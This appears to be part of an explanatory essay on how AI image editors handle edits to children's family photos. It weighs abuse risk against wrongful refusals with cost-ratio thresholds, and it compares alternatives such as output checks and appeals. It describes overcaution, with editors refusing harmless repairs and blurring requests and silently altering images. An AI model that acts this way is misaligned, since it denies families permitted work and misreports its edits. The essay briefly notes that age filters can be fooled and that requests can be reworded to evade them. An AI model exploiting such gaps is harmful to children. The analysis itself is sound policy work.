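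Defenders of a ban can also point out that abuse does grave and lasting harm. A sexualised picture may circulate for years, whereas a refused parent still has the original and can try again, use another editor or pay a retoucher. H already includes the gravity of the harm, so it shouldn't count again. But permanence adds a reason for caution when the company is unsure of the numbers. The company can reverse a ban that proves too strict, as OpenAI did with its 2022 ban on faces, but it can't recall a picture that has spread. That favours starting with a strict rule and relaxing it as evidence comes in, but not keeping the rule for years without collecting evidence.

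The value of a ban depends heavily on how well the narrower checks work. If H is 10,000 times B and the checks stop 98% of abusive edits, banning all edits to children's photos is worthwhile only when more than about one request in 200 is abusive. If the checks stop 80%, the threshold falls to about one in 2,000. The invented rate of one in 1,000 would therefore justify a ban in the second case but not the first. Because companies can't lawfully test their checks with CSAM, they may not know how well the checks work, and a cautious company might keep the ban.

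Companies also can't verify that a user is the child's parent, and verification would be of limited use because some parents abuse their children. Most repairs, such as brightening a birthday photo, are harmless no matter who requests them. The user's identity matters more for edits such as putting a child in a new outfit, so the inability to verify parents is a stronger reason to restrict those edits than to refuse repairs.

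Finally, simple rules are harder to evade. If an editor accepts no photos of children, rewording the request doesn't help an abuser. If it allows repairs but forbids sexual edits, the abuser can try to describe a sexual edit as a repair.

A ban on children's photos depends on software that judges age, and people can fool that software. Firefly accepted two pictures of women after a volunteer made them look older. An abuser could try the same with a teenager's photo, although ageing the face would partly defeat the purpose by making the victim harder to recognise. The ban is probably still somewhat harder to evade than a rule based on wording.

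### The case against refusing broadly

If a broad rule made OpenAI's models wrongly block one request in 1,000, at 3 billion images a week, they would turn away 3 million harmless requests. If H is 10,000 times B, that weekly loss would equal the harm from 300 successful abusive edits. The loss is easy to overlook because each person experiences it as a minor annoyance. Jang made this point in 2025 as part of an argument against broad restrictions.

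The formula adds up small annoyances until they equal a harm as serious as the abuse of a child. Someone could object that three million people who are each refused a retouched sky haven't together suffered one great harm. Anyone who accepts that objection will want a much higher ratio or a different method.

A family may have only one photo of a brother who died at six, and may want it repaired before a funeral on Friday. If blocking that repair does 100 times as much harm as blocking an ordinary one, H is only 100 times B. The threshold then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, so a rule designed for the average selfie would be too strict for this photo.

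PetaPixel's *'Restoring' Old Photos With AI Is a Fundamentally Broken Concept* (2026) gives a reason to place less value on the restorations that refusals block. Its writer describes visiting the Opificio delle Pietre Dure, an art conservation institute in Florence, where scientists disliked the word "restoration" because replacing what is missing means inventing it. The article applies the same objection to family photos, since software that sharpens a blurred face adds details that aren't in the print. In one example, software turned a young man's jacket blue, though nothing in the black-and-white original showed its colour.

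On this view, a family whose edit is refused still has the only authentic record and has lost only a guess at what is missing. This argument is good when the damage has destroyed a face, but much weaker for cropping, correcting faded colours or removing a scratch from an empty patch of sand. Many families also know that a restored face is partly a guess and still want a copy to display while they keep the original safe.

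Wrongful refusals may fall unevenly on different groups. An editor that refuses 3% of harmless requests overall could refuse 2% of those from nine-tenths of its users and 12% of those from the remaining tenth. Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, warn that moderation may penalise content about marginalised groups more than other content. They propose comparing how often a system completes the task for different groups and setting a limit on the gap. Proebsting, Anigboro and Crawford (2024) raise a similar concern about filters for AI-written text, asking whose stories won't be told. Neither paper measures refusals to edit family photos.

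If a filter makes more errors for some groups than for others, that is a stronger reason to publish results by group and improve the classifier than to allow more edits. Relaxing every filter to treat users more equally could leave women with less protection, and they are the main victims of non-consensual intimate imagery.

The remaining argument against broad refusal, that blocked users go elsewhere, favours allowing more edits only if abusers switch more readily than families do. If half of blocked abusers succeed with another tool, each block prevents only half of H, and the threshold rises from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. If half of the refused parents also get the repair elsewhere, B halves too, and the threshold returns to 1 in 10,000.

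Determined abusers will probably switch to open-weight editors. Many of the people who used Grok to undress women seem to have been less determined, since the number of pictures fell sharply once X required payment. However, some may have moved to Grok's own app, where outsiders couldn't count the pictures. Families also switch editors, as sswitze1 did from Firefly to Google's. A parent who switches may give a child's photo to a company that protects it less carefully.

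### Whether child abuse should have a price

Some people will object to putting any value on H, because they see protecting a child from sexual abuse as a duty that no number of tidier photos can justify neglecting. The objection is stronger when the person choosing the value works for a company that profits from each edit and won't suffer the harm. Companies do ban the abuse itself absolutely. For example, OpenAI's ban on sexualising children has no exceptions.

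The formula applies to requests whose purpose is uncertain, not to whether CSAM should be allowed. A company can't avoid deciding how to handle those requests. If H were infinite, the threshold would be zero, and the company would have to block any request with the slightest chance of being abusive. It would have to refuse even to edit a photo of an empty garden, since a user might have found some way to hide a harmful instruction, so it could meet that standard only by closing the editor.

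A company that refuses to choose a ratio still reveals one by which requests it blocks. If it blocks requests only when p is above 1 in 1,000, it is acting as if H were 999 times B. A critic could answer that accepting a risk is different from approving of the exchange. People who drive to work accept some chance of killing a pedestrian without believing that a pedestrian's life is worth a certain number of commutes.

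The company could respect that distinction without using the formula. It would first set the largest share of abusive attempts it will allow through, then block as few harmless requests as possible within that limit. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows how to do this. The company ranks requests by how much more common they are among abusers than among honest users, then blocks from the top of the list until the share of abusive attempts getting through falls to the limit.

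In the invented example, changes of clothes are 20 times as common among abusers as among honest users, while scratch removal is 50 times as common among honest users. The company would therefore block changes of clothes long before scratch removal, whatever value it placed on H. Someone who believes that no benefit to honest users can justify abuse can still object to refusing both requests equally, because that turns away more honest people than the protection requires.

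The company still has to choose the limit, which implies a ratio that anyone with the data could calculate. But this method starts with the protection children receive and produces a miss rate that a regulator could demand to see. It also makes clear that the decision isn't purely technical. Hao and colleagues, who worked at Google, called the choice of what to filter "a normative governance decision".

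### Alternatives to a broad refusal

Most of the alternatives improve one part of the calculation. None has published results for harmless edits to family photos.

| Alternative | What it would improve | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging photo and request together | The estimate of p | OpenAI uses it but has published no separate results |
| Limiting edits to areas away from people | Less of H, because the body stays unchanged | Google has used such a rule but published no results |
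| Relying on output checks | Less of H, because fewer abusive pictures reach the user | OpenAI has measured how many forbidden pictures it catches, but not how many harmless edits it blocks |
| Offering a safe version | Less of H and B | Researchers and OpenAI have tested it, but not on family photos |
| Asking for a declaration of consent | A lower p, if it deters abusers | OpenAI used it in Sora but has published no results |
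| Giving reasons and appeals | Less of B | Some companies do part of this, and users report that it works badly |

Judging the photo and request together, as OpenAI now does, is the most promising approach because it addresses the main weakness of a blanket rule. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* shows why image editors need to do this. When the instruction was harmful, Gemini allowed 13.1% of edits to safe pictures and 12.7% of edits to unsafe ones, so the picture's content made almost no difference.

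Both Gemini and OpenAI's model also blocked about a fifth of requests to blur or otherwise tone down unsafe pictures. A parent who wants to blur part of a toddler's bath photo before sending it to relatives could be refused too, even though the edit would make the picture safer. The study recommends allowing edits that reduce risk and blocking those that increase it. Its results for sexual pictures suggest this is feasible, since the editors responded strongly to what those pictures showed.

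A company could also limit edits to parts of the photo away from people, roughly as Google's old Magic Editor rule did. Today's editors often redraw the whole picture, so a request to repair the sky can still change a face. To prevent this, the software could take only the selected area from the edited version and copy every other pixel from the original. An abuser then couldn't undress anyone by editing the background. A bully could still put something humiliating behind a classmate, so the output would need checking. More seriously, this method can't repair a scratch across a child's chest, where a family may most want help.

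Relying on output checks would let more people try their edits, because the company would judge the finished picture instead of guessing the user's purpose. For restorations, the check should compare the result with the original. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI models that handle both text and images, gives its automated judge both pictures and tells it to identify what the edit introduced or altered. In a faithful repair of the beach photo, the only changes would be where the scratches were. *UniSAFE*'s judge must still flag any forbidden content in the finished picture, even if it was already in the original. The method grades models in research, and there's no evidence yet of how it would treat family photos.

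Better classifiers can reduce both kinds of error at once. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a CSAM classifier on 16 November 2026. In early tests, it flagged 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* adds that human reviewers confirmed 72% of its alerts as previously unknown CSAM.

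If both figures applied to the same images, every 1,000 flags from the old tool would become 520, of which about 374 would be CSAM. Unconfirmed flags would fall by more than three-quarters, from 626 to 146. But the figures may not apply to the same images, and an unconfirmed flag isn't necessarily a harmless family photo. The classifier looks for abuse material, so its results don't measure how many harmless edits an editor refuses. Still, the results suggest that a company can sometimes reduce false alarms without letting more abuse through.

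A company should require stronger evidence to suspend a user than to refuse one edit, because a mistaken suspension does more harm. When OpenAI flags an attempt in ChatGPT to get or make sexual material involving children, it now deletes the conversation and suspends the user for 24 hours, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. Repeated violations can lead to account closure and a report to the police. If the system mistook a parent's innocent request for such an attempt, the parent would lose a day's access as well as the edit. If that made B 20 times larger, the threshold would rise from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500.

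Offering a safe version instead of refusing has the best experimental support, from tests of OpenAI's thinking mode and Zhang and colleagues' tests of SafeEditor, but neither covered restorations. With a real photo, the editor could complete the harmless part of the request and explain what it left out. For example, it might remove every scratch except those on the children's bodies, without changing anything else. This would be more useful than refusing and more honest than adding T-shirts the children weren't wearing.

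A declaration of consent is easy to require, but it probably does little. Twelve of the 14 AI products that Gao and colleagues examined already held users liable for their inputs and outputs, so a declaration would mostly remind people of a responsibility they already had. It might deter a teenager about to edit a classmate's photo as a joke, but not someone willing to lie. If it persuaded half of all abusers to give up, p would fall by about half, which would change the decision only for requests already near the threshold. OpenAI could publish how often people who signed Sora's declaration went on to attempt abuse, which would show whether declarations work.

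Explaining refusals and allowing appeals would help people whose edits are wrongly refused. In the OpenAI forum thread *API Issue*, a developer posted an error message that invited users to contact support if a block was a mistake. The developer declined to do so, describing the help bot as a way of making requests disappear, and said that ChatGPT often accepted requests that failed through the API. In *Moderation cannot be appealed, is this an OpenAI trick?*, another user followed similar instructions, found no way to appeal and got a reply from an AI support agent.

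Explaining exactly which pixels triggered a filter could help abusers, but saying "we don't edit photos of children" only reveals a rule they could discover in a few minutes. A University of Chicago summary of the study by Gao and colleagues recommends giving useful feedback, involving users more in appeals, and replacing outright blocks with warnings where possible. The study didn't test whether these changes reduce wrongful refusals. A warning would suit an uncertain case, such as a haircut edit, better than a suspected attempt to undress someone.

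Having people review appeals may cost less than expected. Suppose OpenAI refused one in 1,000 of its 3 billion weekly image requests, and users appealed one refusal in 100. Reviewers would get 30,000 cases a week. At two minutes each, these would take 1,000 hours, or about 25 full-time staff. If the refusal rate were ten times as high, the company would need about 250. Strangers would have to look at private family pictures, so the company should ask permission before a person reviews one. The appeals would also give the company a sample of its mistakes, including refusals of edits that its rules forbid but most people would consider harmless.
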